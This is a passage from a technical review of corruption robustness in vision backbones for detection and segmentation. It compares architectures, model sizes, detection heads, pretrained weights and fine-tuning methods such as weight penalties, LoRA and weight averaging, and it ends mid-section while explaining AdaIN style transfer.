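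### Fully attentional networks

FAN-S-Hybrid, the best model in that table, belongs to a family that Zhou and colleagues call fully attentional networks. They designed it around a theory of why self-attention helps. On their account, self-attention works like a clustering algorithm: tokens with similar content pull one another toward a shared average, so unrelated noise tends to cancel out. They connect this to the information bottleneck, the idea that a good representation $Z$ of a noisy input $X$ should discard most of $X$ while keeping what it reveals about the clean signal $X'$:

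$$\min_{f(Z \mid X)} \; I(X, Z) - I(Z, X')$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. They show that one step of an algorithm for this problem has the same form as self-attention. The derivation assumes roughly Gaussian clusters with the same spread.

As evidence, Zhou and colleagues fed pure Gaussian noise into ViT-S and found that its magnitude shrank from block to block as the tokens formed fewer, larger groups. The noise shrank less in a ResNet-50. This fits the theory, but a result on random inputs doesn't show that grouping improves accuracy on corrupted photographs. Swin-T is harder for the theory to explain because it uses self-attention and still does worse than ConvNeXt-T. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because its windows are small. If a window contains nothing useful, the softmax still has to give high weight to something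 inside it. That is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the window size alone.

A standard transformer block mixes information between positions with attention, then processes the channels (the individual numbers in each token) with weights that are the same for every image. A fully attentional block also reweights the channels to suit the image:

$$\mathrm{ECA}(Z) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{(W\,\sigma(Z))\,\sigma(\bar{Z})^{\top}}{\sqrt{n}}\right) \odot \mathrm{MLP}(Z)$$

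$Z$ holds the features of $n$ tokens, $\bar{Z}$ is their average over channels, $\sigma$ is a softmax over positions, and $W$ is a learned matrix. The block compares each channel's pattern across the image with the average pattern to compute a weight between 0 and 1, then multiplies the channel's output by that weight. This can suppress channels that respond mostly to irrelevant detail.

On ImageNet-C, a first version of this idea raised ViT-S from 58.1% to 61.7%. Squeeze-and-excitation in the same position gave 62.0%, and the version in the formula gave 64.6%. Fully attentional blocks also raised Swin-T by 4.0 points and ConvNeXt-T by 1.7. These comparisons isolate the effect of one component reasonably well, but they only cover classifiers.

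The advantage of the complete backbone carries over to dense prediction, although its size varies. FAN-S-Hybrid beats Swin-T by 9.3 points on ImageNet-C, 19.1 on Cityscapes-C and 6.2 on COCO-C. It also has higher clean accuracy on all three datasets. The hybrid uses ConvNeXt's convolutions in its two early stages and attention later, so its results aren't evidence for using attention throughout the network. It also needs about 50% more computation than Swin-T on an ImageNet-sized image.

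### What larger comparisons add

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* provides the broadest evidence, covering 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors. In both tasks, models with transformer backbones were more robust to corruption than those with CNN backbones, though the difference between the groups was small on clean images.

The grouping makes this finding less clear. In segmentation, the transformer group includes InternImage, one of the most robust models in the study, even though it is built from deformable convolutions, whose filters can shift their sampling points to fit the image. In detection, all eleven transformer backbones on the list of COCO models are versions of Swin. Five are Swin-L, the largest version, used in recent, heavily trained detectors such as GLIP and MM Grounding DINO. The CNN group consists mostly of ResNets and ResNeXts in older detectors. Comparing the two groups therefore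 also compares model sizes, training data and years of publication.

The benchmark reports one exception among detectors, ConvNeXt-B, a modern CNN that was about as robust as the transformers. It was tested in only one detector, RTMDet, which was also tested with Swin-B, a transformer of similar size. Five more detectors come with both ConvNeXt-S and Swin-S: Cascade R-CNN, Deformable DETR, PAA, Sparse R-CNN and TOOD. Comparing backbones within each of these detectors would be fairer than comparing CNNs and transformers as groups, but the published analysis pools the detectors.

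Clean accuracy is a useful first filter. Among the detectors, it had a strong positive correlation with the worst score under corruption, and the correlation in segmentation was also positive. The backbone can still break the pattern. With ResNet-50, the recent detectors DINO, DDQ-DETR and Co-DETR had decent clean accuracy and very poor robustness. With Swin-L, DINO and DDQ-DETR were among the more robust models. (This DINO is a detector and has nothing to do with DINOv2.)

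For segmentation, the benchmark also included tests of Cityscapes-trained models on ACDC, a dataset of real driving images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The models' average scores on the 15 synthetic corruptions at severity 3 correlated very strongly with their ACDC scores. Scores on synthetic snow alone also correlated strongly with ACDC scores, but scores on synthetic fog and brightness correlated only weakly. This supports using mPC to shortlist backbones for outdoor use. It doesn't show that raising one model's mPC will improve that model in real weather, because the correlation may just mean that models that are better overall do better on both tests.

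Pathak and colleagues reached a similar view of backbones from their open-vocabulary detectors. Detectors with similar backbones had similar rPC, with only three exceptions out of 23. One of the detectors, GLEE, was trained with different backbones in the same framework. After the second stage of training, it kept 52% of its clean accuracy on pixelated COCO images with a ResNet-50 backbone, 69% with Swin-L and 85% with EVA-02, another large transformer. However, the transformers were several times larger than the ResNet and began from different pretrained weights.

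None of these studies includes a state-space backbone such as VMamba. These backbones replace attention with a scan: the network reads the patches one after another and updates a running summary, $h_t$, at each step:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the current patch, $y_t$ is the output for it, and the matrices $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ control what the summary keeps, adds and passes on. VMamba scans the image along four routes so that each position receives information from every direction. Computation grows in proportion to the number of patches rather than its square, which suits the large images common in detection. But results for Swin and ConvNeXt can't be used to predict how noise or blur affects the running summary, so a developer needs COCO-C scores for VMamba under the same head before ranking it against them.

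### How much size helps

Bigger versions of the same backbone are usually more robust, and the benefit can be much larger than clean scores suggest. Zhou and colleagues give these results for SegFormer on Cityscapes:

| Version | Backbone parameters (millions) | Clean mIoU | Cityscapes-C | rPC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 3.4 | 76.2 | 48.8 | 64.0 |
| B1 | 13.1 | 78.4 | 52.7 | 67.2 |
| B2 | 24.2 | 81.0 | 59.6 | 73.6 |
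| B5 | 81.4 | 82.4 | 65.8 | 79.9 |

Going from B2 to B5 roughly doubles the computation and adds only 1.4 points on clean images but 6.2 on corrupted ones. Judged on clean accuracy alone, B5 might not seem worth the extra computation. Size can't explain SegFormer's lead over the older CNNs, however, because B0 beats DeepLabv3+ with ResNet-101 by 9.4 points on Cityscapes-C with a backbone about one fourteenth the size, though it scores 0.9 points lower on clean images.

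The gains from size also level off in some families. On ImageNet-C, Zhou and colleagues list 60.4% for both the 50-million-parameter and the 88-million-parameter Swin, and 61.7% for both of the corresponding ConvNeXts. *Panoptic SegFormer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result for panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and also separates individual objects. Its model with a PVTv2-B5 backbone, at 105 million parameters in total, scored nearly the same on corrupted images as its model with Swin-L, at 221 million.

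Size is a weaker guide to robustness across different architectures. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* found only a moderate correlation between parameter count and robustness in detection, and a weaker one in segmentation. Pathak and colleagues found higher correlations on COCO, of 0.68 for pixelation, 0.78 for air turbulence and 0.77 for motion blur. But their small models were often CNNs and their large ones were transformers, so these figures combine the effects of size and architecture.

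Pathak and colleagues suggest that depth matters more than parameter count. Under turbulence and motion blur, Swin-L and EVA-02 were about equally robust, and both have 24 blocks, although EVA-02 has over 100 million more parameters. Swin-B came close to both, and they recommend it when resources are limited. They list Swin-B with 12 blocks, but the standard version has 24, which would fit their explanation better. Swin-B is both deeper and wider than Swin-T, so comparing the two can't separate the effects of depth and width. Under pixelation, however, EVA-02 kept 16 percentage points more of its clean accuracy than Swin-L in the GLEE results.

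### Whether the head matters

Michaelis and colleagues concluded from their 2019 detection benchmark that the choice of head adds little robustness and the backbone matters more. Later evidence mostly agrees. In *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, detectors that use object queries (learned vectors that each search the image for one object) were the most accurate on clean images, but they were no more robust than detectors with other heads, except for a few with large Swin backbones. Pathak and colleagues cite another study in which gains in robustness came from the backbone rather than the neck or head, and they found that the neck barely changed how much the features of clean and pixelated images overlapped.

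Li and colleagues disagree in the case of panoptic segmentation. They argue that the head has more influence in more complex tasks, and they credit their mask decoder. Each query in this decoder attends to the image features at three resolutions. The decoder enlarges the resulting attention maps to a common size, stacks them, and converts them into a mask with a layer of only 200 parameters. During training, every decoder layer has to produce a good mask, so the attention learns early to focus on the right region. MaskFormer, the main competing model, builds its masks with a convolutional decoder.

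Their scores use panoptic quality (PQ), which combines the share of segments the model identifies correctly with how closely its masks fit. The scores on corrupted images are averages over 16 corruptions on 2,000 COCO images.

| Backbone | Model | Clean PQ | Corrupted PQ | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Panoptic FCN | 43.8 | 26.8 | 61.2 |
| ResNet-50 | MaskFormer | 47.0 | 29.5 | 62.8 |
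| ResNet-50 | Deformable DETR | 47.6 | 30.3 | 63.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Panoptic SegFormer | 50.0 | 32.9 | 65.8 |
| Swin-L | MaskFormer | 52.9 | 41.7 | 78.8 |
| Swin-L | Panoptic SegFormer | 55.8 | 47.2 | 84.6 |

Li and colleagues rest their argument on the Swin-L models, where Panoptic SegFormer leads MaskFormer by 2.9 points on clean images and 5.5 on corrupted ones. Its head therefore seems to add robustness beyond its better clean accuracy. With ResNet-50, however, the leads are 3.0 and 3.4, and one would expect a clearer benefit there too if the mask decoder itself were more robust. JPEG compression gives the strongest evidence that the head helps, because the lead is about 7 points with either backbone, but in snow the lead is 9.6 points with Swin-L and 3.9 with ResNet-50.

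The two models also differ in how they refine features before the decoder, how they assign queries to objects and background, how they resolve overlapping masks and how long they train. Li and colleagues tested several of these parts separately, but only on clean images, so their explanation is a hypothesis. Even in their results, the backbone matters more, since replacing ResNet-50 with Swin-L adds 12.2 points under corruption for MaskFormer and 14.3 for Panoptic SegFormer.

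The choice of head can probably add a few points or reduce the robustness the backbone provides. In Kamann and Rother's benchmark, for example, a multi-scale module found by architecture search made DeepLabv3+ less robust. Most projects should choose the backbone first, and a head that suits the task and hardware is good enough until there is time to test alternatives.

### What a controlled comparison would require

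Let $P(a, r)$ be the mPC of architecture $a$ after training with recipe $r$. A comparison of a new model with an old published score mixes two effects:

$$P(\text{new},\text{new}) - P(\text{old},\text{old}) = \underbrace{P(\text{new},\text{new}) - P(\text{old},\text{new})}_{\text{architecture}} + \underbrace{P(\text{old},\text{new}) - P(\text{old},\text{old})}_{\text{recipe}}$$

The SegFormer table lacks $P(\text{old},\text{new})$, the score of DeepLabv3+ after training with SegFormer's recipe. Training SegFormer with DeepLabv3+'s recipe would also help show whether the architecture's advantage depends on the recipe.

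A comparison that could settle the matter would need to:

- pretrain both backbones on the same images with the same augmentation, and tune the learning rate separately for each with an equal budget;
- attach the same head, then fine-tune and test at the same image size;
- include several sizes of each backbone, so that neither wins just because it is bigger or needs more computation;
- repeat the comparison with a second head, to see whether the ranking of backbones changes;
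- run every model through the same corruption code, with several seeds.

This takes four pretraining runs (two backbones at one size, each with two recipes) and 24 fine-tuning runs (each pretrained backbone with two heads and three seeds). Explaining SegFormer in particular would take further runs that change one part at a time, for example restoring non-overlapping patches or positional encoding, and measure the effect on Cityscapes-C.

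Few developers can afford to repeat pretraining, so most have to use released weights. They can compare a modern CNN and a transformer of similar size using the same head, fine-tuning schedule and test code. This will identify the better released backbone for their images, but it can't show whether the difference comes from the architecture or the pretrained weights.

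## Choosing pretrained weights and how far to fine-tune them

Starting from an ImageNet classifier that was given extra robustness training usually makes a detector or segmentation model more robust than starting from an ordinary classifier. But the gain can be small, and full fine-tuning on clean images can remove part of it. Pretraining on much larger image collections has produced bigger gains, but these can also depend on how far fine-tuning moves the weights.

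### Robust classifiers as backbones

In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) tested this question most directly by comparing a regular ResNet-50, one made robust with ANT, one made robust with DeepAugment plus AugMix, and a plain Swin-T. All four were trained on the same ImageNet images, and Swin-T is about the same size as a ResNet-50 (28 million parameters against 25 million).

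The models used a Mask R-CNN head for COCO and UperNet, a segmentation decoder that combines features from several scales, for ADE20K. One set of runs froze the backbone, and another trained the whole network. Each model was then scored on clean images and on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions.

The table shows the percentage of clean accuracy that each model with a frozen backbone lost under corruption (100 minus rPC). The last column averages the groups, weighted by the number of corruptions in each.

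| Test images | Backbone | Noise | Blur | Digital | Weather | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Regular ResNet-50 | 36.1 | 44.0 | 21.2 | 17.6 | 29.3 |
| COCO | ResNet-50, ANT | 21.9 | 39.3 | 17.7 | 16.2 | 23.9 |
| COCO | ResNet-50, DeepAugment + AugMix | 16.4 | 29.3 | 15.5 | 11.3 | 18.2 |
| COCO | Swin-T | 18.0 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 10.1 | 21.3 |
| ADE20K | Regular ResNet-50 | 49.0 | 29.4 | 17.0 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
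| ADE20K | ResNet-50, ANT | 17.8 | 23.4 | 13.0 | 25.6 | 20.1 |
| ADE20K | ResNet-50, DeepAugment + AugMix | 20.1 | 19.5 | 13.0 | 19.1 | 17.8 |
| ADE20K | Swin-T | 13.6 | 23.5 | 16.4 | 14.3 | 17.2 |

Robustness carries over when the backbone is frozen. DeepAugment plus AugMix cut the average loss by more than a third on both datasets. The gains are largest for corruptions that resemble the pretraining augmentation. ANT, which trains on noise, cut the noise loss on ADE20K from 49.0% to 17.8% but left the weather loss almost unchanged.

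These losses aren't comparable with standard COCO-C results. Yamada and Otani's fully fine-tuned ResNet-50, pretrained with PRIME, scored 36.4 AP on clean COCO images and 28.3 on corrupted ones, a loss of 22%, while the Mask R-CNN baseline of Michaelis and colleagues lost half its accuracy. Yamada and Otani don't state their severity levels, but the small losses suggest mild ones. They also note that freezing lowers clean accuracy.

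### Why full fine-tuning favours Swin-T

With full fine-tuning, both robustified ResNets still lost a smaller share of their accuracy than the regular ResNet. But Swin-T lost the least on both COCO and ADE20K, even though the ResNet trained with DeepAugment and AugMix was the most robust of the four on ImageNet-C.

Yamada and Otani's explanation is that fine-tuning can overwrite robustness learned through augmentation during pretraining, because that robustness is stored in the weights, but it does not change the architecture, which can also be a source of robustness.

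The COCO results fit this explanation well. The ResNet with DeepAugment and AugMix beat Swin-T when both backbones were frozen, but fell behind when they were fine-tuned. ADE20K is weaker evidence, since Swin-T already had a slight lead with frozen weights.

The models in this comparison also differ in more than architecture. The Swin-T models used Swin's published training settings, while the ResNets used a software toolbox's default settings with a tuned learning rate. Swin's standard ImageNet recipe also includes strong augmentation. In a separate comparison by Zhou and colleagues, ConvNeXt-T, a CNN, beat Swin-T on Cityscapes-C. The comparison of Swin-T with the ResNets is therefore a good reason to prefer Swin-T to a robustified ResNet-50, but it provides little evidence about transformers in general.

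If full fine-tuning overwrites robustness, smaller updates should preserve more of it. Yamada and Otani tested this by fine-tuning the PRIME-pretrained ResNet-50 at three learning rates with the same computing budget. Lower rates reduced the percentage loss under corruption, but they also reduced clean accuracy and, on COCO, the absolute score on corrupted images. The smaller percentage loss is consistent with overwriting, but the models trained at low rates may have been undertrained. A longer run at a low rate would show whether clean accuracy can recover without a loss of robustness.

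The amount of pretraining data also mattered in these experiments. Larger Swin models generally lost less performance under corruption, but Swin-B did worse than the smaller Swin-S when both were pretrained only on standard ImageNet. With pretraining on the larger ImageNet-22k, Swin-B was more robust than Swin-S.

### Adversarially trained weights

Adversarial training minimizes the loss under the worst allowed pixel change:

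$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $\theta$ the model's weights, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss and $\delta$ the pixel change. The budget $\epsilon$ limits the total size of the change.

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found that adversarially trained weights can improve clean accuracy on new tasks, even though they lower it on ImageNet. With frozen features, the best adversarially trained network reached 95.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, against 81.3% for a standard one. With full fine-tuning, the gap narrowed, with scores of 98.7% and 97.7%. The best adversarial weights also beat standard weights for detection on PASCAL VOC and COCO and for instance segmentation on COCO. But the PASCAL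 VOC comparison was between the best of twelve adversarially trained networks and a single standard one, which gave the adversarial side more chances to score higher.

Yamada and Otani took four ResNet-50s that Salman and colleagues had adversarially trained with perturbation budgets of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5, and measured their corruption robustness after full fine-tuning. The network with the smallest budget was the most robust on ImageNet-C, but on COCO and ADE20K larger budgets gave smaller percentage losses under corruption, though also lower clean accuracy. They conclude that adversarial pretraining doesn't help robustness transfer.

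The two papers' results are consistent, because one measures clean accuracy and the other measures the share of it that survives corruption. Accuracy under corruption (mPC) improves only if the larger surviving share (rPC) makes up for the lower clean accuracy. If clean AP falls from 36 to 32, for example, rPC has to rise from 50% to more than 56% for mPC to improve.

Large budgets look especially risky for detection. Salman and colleagues found that the best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but roughly ten times smaller for their other classification datasets. They suggest that training with a large budget makes a network ignore fine detail, and that fine detail matters more in some datasets than in others. If that's right, detection would suffer most on small objects. A small budget may still be worth trying to improve clean accuracy.

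### Stylized-ImageNet weights

Michaelis and colleagues tested backbones pretrained on Stylized-ImageNet, fine-tuning them on ordinary photographs. They used a Faster R-CNN without a feature pyramid, so the baselines are lower than in their main results.

| Pretraining images | PASCAL VOC clean (AP50) | PASCAL-C | COCO clean (AP) | COCO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.9 | 45.7 | 31.8 | 15.5 |
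| Stylized-ImageNet | 75.1 | 48.2 | 29.8 | 15.3 |
| Both | 78.0 | 50.6 | 31.1 | 16.0 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 79.0 | 48.9 | 32.3 | 16.2 |

The best mixture gained 4.9 points on PASCAL-C but only 0.7 on COCO-C. COCO has about seven times as many training images as PASCAL VOC, so fine-tuning may have overwritten more of the pretraining. COCO's stricter score and smaller objects could also explain the difference, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

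The last two rows are weak evidence that further training may overwrite some robustness. Another round of training on ordinary ImageNet raised clean accuracy on PASCAL VOC by one point but lowered the score on corrupted images by 1.7. On COCO both scores rose slightly, so the pattern isn't consistent. For COCO, these weights alone are barely worth the effort.

### Limiting how far the weights move

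Saito, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Backbone*, tested ways to fine-tune a detector without losing what its backbone learned in pretraining. In plain fine-tuning, the head starts from random weights, so its early errors cause large, fairly arbitrary updates to the backbone. They instead trained the head first, with the backbone frozen, and then trained the whole detector.

They then add a penalty for moving the backbone away from its pretrained weights:

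$$L(w) = L_{\text{det}}(w) + \lambda \sum_i \mathrm{RGN}_i\,\lVert w_i - w_i^{\text{pre}}\rVert^2$$

Here $L_{\text{det}}$ is the usual detection loss, $w_i$ is a current backbone weight and $w_i^{\text{pre}}$ is its pretrained value. RGN, the relative gradient norm, is the size of the gradient divided by the size of the weights. It estimates how much fine-tuning will change each part of the backbone, so the penalty is strongest where the largest changes are likely. The constant $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty.

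The COCO results for a ResNet-50 detector are:

| Fine-tuning method | Clean AP | COCO-C | rPC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 36.5 | 20.2 | 55.3 |
| Head first, then everything | 38.5 | 22.7 | 58.9 |
| Head first, with weight penalty | 37.7 | 25.1 | 66.5 |
| Same, with squeeze-and-excitation blocks | 37.2 | 25.7 | 69.0 |

The penalty raised AP by 2.4 on corrupted images and lowered it by 0.8 on clean ones. This is the clearest evidence here that changing the pretrained weights less improves corruption robustness, because the two runs differ only in the penalty. Saito and colleagues also chose $\lambda$ on watercolor images and reused it for COCO, so they didn't tune it to COCO-C. The benefit of training the head first is less certain because this method adds a training stage, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

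Backbones vary a lot in how much they lose in fine-tuning. The next table shows detectors trained on PASCAL VOC and tested on comics, watercolors and clip art, which are unfamiliar but not corrupted. Each cell gives AP on ordinary photographs, then average AP on the three art sets.

| Backbone and pretraining data | Frozen | Everything at once | Head first, then everything | With weight penalty |
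|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Instagram | 44.6 / 17.4 | 50.4 / 12.8 | 52.6 / 14.3 | 52.9 / 20.3 |
| EfficientNet-B2, JFT | 40.2 / 16.0 | 53.4 / 20.8 | 55.3 / 22.5 | 54.2 / 23.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-21k | 39.7 / 14.3 | 60.6 / 17.1 | 62.3 / 19.1 | 61.4 / 20.7 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet-21k | 49.5 / 22.6 | 62.3 / 21.9 | 62.8 / 23.1 | 61.9 / 26.5 |

ResNet did worse on art images after plain fine-tuning than when kept frozen, but EfficientNet and ConvNeXt did better. Saito and colleagues link this difference to relative gradient norm (RGN), which was 1.34 for ResNet, 0.13 for ConvNeXt and 0.06 for EfficientNet. They suggest that squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which EfficientNet has, limit large updates. Across 14 backbones, those with a higher RGN tended to improve less on unfamiliar images relative to their improvement on ordinary ones.

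In their comparison of ResNet-50 weights, those pretrained on the huge Instagram collection averaged 12.8 on the art sets after plain fine-tuning, slightly below the 13.2 from ordinary ImageNet weights. ImageNet weights trained with AugMix reached 15.8. When the head was trained first and the penalty was added, the Instagram weights led with 20.3, against 18.6 for AugMix and 16.6 for ordinary ImageNet. A large pretrained model may therefore perform poorly because of how it was fine-tuned.

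It's also possible to fine-tune normally and then move the weights part of the way back. Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025), in *WiSE-OD*, average a pretrained detector and its fine-tuned version, weight by weight:

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{fine}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

One study adapted COCO detectors to infrared images of pedestrians and tested them on 14 corruptions at the highest severity. With Faster R-CNN, full fine-tuning scored 56.4 AP50 on the corrupted images, a frozen backbone 71.0 and an averaged model 75.1. The averaged model also scored highest on clean infrared images, at 96.1 against 93.7 for full fine-tuning.

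Freezing wasn't a reliable substitute for weight averaging. With RetinaNet, a different detector, freezing scored 60.4 under corruption, full fine-tuning 61.1 and weight averaging 73.7. Overall scores can also hide failures on particular corruptions. On low-contrast images, the frozen Faster R-CNN scored 51.5 AP50, the weight-averaged one 10.6 and the fully fine-tuned one zero. Weight averaging needs a pretrained detector that already works somewhat on the new task, so it doesn't apply directly when only the backbone is pretrained. Medeiros and colleagues also tested only infrared images, which differ more from the pretraining data than ordinary photographs do.

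### DINOv2 in the BRAVO challenge

The 2024 BRAVO challenge tested segmentation models for driving on six sets of difficult images. One set comes from ACDC, and others have simulated raindrops or lens flare, replaced backgrounds, or objects the model has never seen. In the main track, entrants could use only Cityscapes as labeled training data.

In *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*, Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024) attached a single linear layer to DINOv2 and fine-tuned the whole model for 40 epochs. They set the backbone's learning rate to a tenth of the rate for the rest of the model, which they say worked better in practice.

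The BRAVO index combines accuracy, the reliability of the model's confidence scores and the detection of unfamiliar objects. The table gives mIoU separately. All these versions use patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

| Backbone | Pretraining | Decoder | mIoU | BRAVO index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | DeiT-III, on ImageNet | linear | 44.9 | 54.1 |
| ViT-S | DINOv2 | linear | 66.5 | 69.9 |
| ViT-B | DINOv2 | linear | 71.7 | 75.5 |
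| ViT-L | DINOv2 | linear | 75.9 | 77.2 |
| ViT-g | DINOv2 | linear | 77.6 | 76.1 |
| ViT-g | DINOv2 | Mask2Former | 78.2 | 64.5 |

The two ViT-S models share an architecture size and a decoder, so comparing them isolates the effect of pretraining fairly well. DINOv2 gained 21.6 mIoU, far more than any robust ImageNet classifier in this section gained on its task. But the comparison can't show which part of DINOv2's pretraining helps, because that pretraining used more images than ImageNet contains, used no labels, and taught the small model partly by having it imitate a much larger one.

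The win also depended on how the challenge scored confidence. A version with smaller patches won with an index of 77.9, while SegFormer-B5, one of the organizers' baselines, had 47.1. The gap in mIoU was much narrower, at 76.7 against 67.4, and one combination of other models reached 73.9. The more elaborate Mask2Former decoder had the highest mIoU in the table, but its less reliable confidence scores lowered its index.

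Kerssies and colleagues didn't report results with DINOv2 frozen, so their win doesn't show that full fine-tuning is the best way to use it. They also gave no clean Cityscapes scores, so readers can't calculate rPC from their results. The challenge has no separate test for noise, blur or compression.

Entrants in a second track could train on several labeled driving datasets. The best entry had an index of 62.6, and Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, were surprised that the extra freedom didn't produce better results. The tracks had different entrants and backbones, so comparing them isn't a controlled test of more labeled data.

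The amount of pretraining data alone may not be a reliable guide to choosing a checkpoint. Pathak and colleagues found only weak to moderate correlations (0.35 to 0.42) between pretraining size and robustness on COCO among open-vocabulary detectors. These figures mostly concern the data used to pretrain the whole detector, so they don't rule out a large benefit from better backbone pretraining.

### Frozen backbones and adapters since 2025

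*DINOv3* (2025) introduced the successor to DINOv2 and set a new detection record on COCO by training only a detection module with 100 million parameters and keeping the backbone frozen. The detector's lead was especially large on COCO-O, a test set with natural shifts such as unusual image styles and weather.

*COCO-O* (2023) also defines effective robustness, which measures whether a detector does better than its clean accuracy would predict:

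$$\mathrm{ER} = \mathrm{AP}_{\text{COCO-O}} - \beta(\mathrm{AP}_{\text{COCO}})$$

The function $\beta$ is a straight line fitted to 11 classic detectors. The DINOv3 detector did much better than its high COCO score would suggest, but its decoder was also trained on extra detection data from Objects365. COCO-O doesn't measure noise or compression. For those corruptions, the closest evidence is the Cityscapes-C result from *GIFT*, where a frozen DINOv2 scored nearly twice as high as a conventional Faster R-CNN.

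Adapters are a compromise between freezing and full fine-tuning. They leave the pretrained weights alone and train small additions. The best-known method is LoRA, which adds the product of two narrow matrices to a weight matrix $W_0$:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{m \times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times n}$$

The rank $r$ limits how flexible the change can be. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, full fine-tuning trains about a million weights, while LoRA with rank 32 trains about 66,000. According to the survey *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), most methods that adapt foundation models to unfamiliar scenes freeze the backbone and add an adapter.

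In two papers, full fine-tuning did worse than freezing the backbone or adapting it with LoRA. *CrossEarth-Gate* (2025) segmented satellite and aerial images, and a frozen DINOv2-S averaged 59.6 mIoU on unfamiliar domains, compared with 49.3 for a fully fine-tuned one. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) trained models to locate forged regions in photographs. With a ViT-B backbone, LoRA at rank 64 averaged an F1 score of 0.780, compared with 0.726 for full fine-tuning. A larger LoRA model scored highest under every type of image damage.

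Pathak and colleagues fine-tuned GLIP, an open-vocabulary detector, on the driving images in BDD100k. They either updated all its weights or froze them and trained only 2.4 million added parameters, which adjust features inside the backbone and exchange information between its layers. Full fine-tuning scored much higher on BDD100k itself, at 66.4 against 55.2. On Foggy Cityscapes, though, the added parameters scored 28.2 and full fine-tuning 26.9, and the two were level on DAWN, a set of real bad-weather photographs. Full fine-tuning also reduced GLIP's COCO accuracy from 46.6 to 3.0, while with the added parameters it fell only to 33.4.

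Medical images gave the opposite result in *MedFM-Robust* (2026), which tested two segmentation models under 19 types of image corruption. Full fine-tuning had the highest clean accuracy and lost the least under corruption, an average of 0.025 IoU, compared with 0.029 for training only the decoder and 0.048 for LoRA. Medical images may need larger changes to the backbone because they look so different from ordinary photographs, but the models started from weights already adapted to medical images, which weakens that explanation.

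Full fine-tuning doesn't necessarily ruin a foundation model on street scenes. *FisherTune* (2025) reports 71.7 mIoU on ACDC for a DINOv2-L fully fine-tuned on Cityscapes. The same approach reached 75.2 in rain and 76.8 in snow, but only 50.4 on one fog dataset and 47.7 on one night-driving dataset.

Some of the disagreement may come from adapter settings. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) found that on one skin dataset, full fine-tuning beat rank-8 LoRA but lost to rank-32 LoRA. The differences were below half a point but statistically significant. The type of adapter also matters. In *MoPET* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, LoRA was among the most robust methods under corruption, while another adapter, AdaptFormer, had a median loss of 19.3 percentage points. The most robust combination of model and tuning method was DINOv3 with full fine-tuning.

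Adapters can also reduce clean accuracy. *GD-FPS* (2025) compared ways of training a small share of a Swin-L's parameters for segmentation on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes. None of the general-purpose methods except its own beat full fine-tuning.

### Choosing how much to train

No method is best in every case, so it makes sense to begin with two runs. The first trains only the head on a frozen backbone, which takes little compute. The second continues from that head and trains the whole model, with the backbone's learning rate at about a tenth of the head's. The model with the higher mPC on the validation corruptions is the one to keep, provided its accuracy on clean images is acceptable.

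These results can then guide the choice:

- Freeze the backbone if it is a large foundation model and the frozen version is already accurate enough on clean images. With the older backbones in the PASCAL VOC comparison, freezing cost between 6 and 21 AP.
- Use a low backbone learning rate for most ResNet, ConvNeXt and Swin backbones. If the model still loses robustness, add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights before trying a different checkpoint.
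- Try adapters if the frozen model isn't accurate enough but full fine-tuning does worse on corrupted images, or if several tasks have to share one backbone. Test at least two ranks, such as 8 and 32.
- Use full fine-tuning at an ordinary learning rate when the images differ greatly from the pretraining data, and only if it also beats the more cautious run on corrupted images.

If the pretrained model is already a working detector for the same kind of object, its weights are also worth averaging with the fine-tuned ones. Averaging requires no further training and doesn't slow the detector down.

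## Training on stylized and texture-free images

Developers can also change the training images. One method repaints them in the style of random paintings, and another, for segmentation, blends them with flat colors. Both are based on the idea that networks rely too much on texture, which noise and compression easily damage, and too little on shape. Both methods raise accuracy on corrupted images, but there is only weak evidence that this is because the networks rely more on shape.

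### How style transfer works

Style transfer keeps the layout of one image (the content) and gives it the colors and textures of another (the style). Michaelis and colleagues used a fast version called adaptive instance normalization, or AdaIN, which Huang and Belongie published in 2017. It has three steps:

1. A frozen encoder $f$, taken from the early layers of an ImageNet classifier, turns the training photograph $c$ and a painting $s$ into grids of features.
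2. AdaIN rescales each channel of the photograph's features so that its mean and standard deviation match those of the painting.
3. A decoder $g$ turns the rescaled features back into an image.

The second step is

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(f(c), f(s)) = \sigma(f(s))\,\frac{f(c)-\mu(f(c))}{\sigma(f(c))} + \mu(f(s))$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of a channel over all positions in the image. Suppose a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in the photograph, and mean 5 and standard deviation 3 in the painting. A feature value of 3 is one standard deviation above the photograph's mean, so it becomes 8, which is one standard deviation above the painting's mean.

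A strength setting $\alpha$ controls how much of the new style reaches the decoder:

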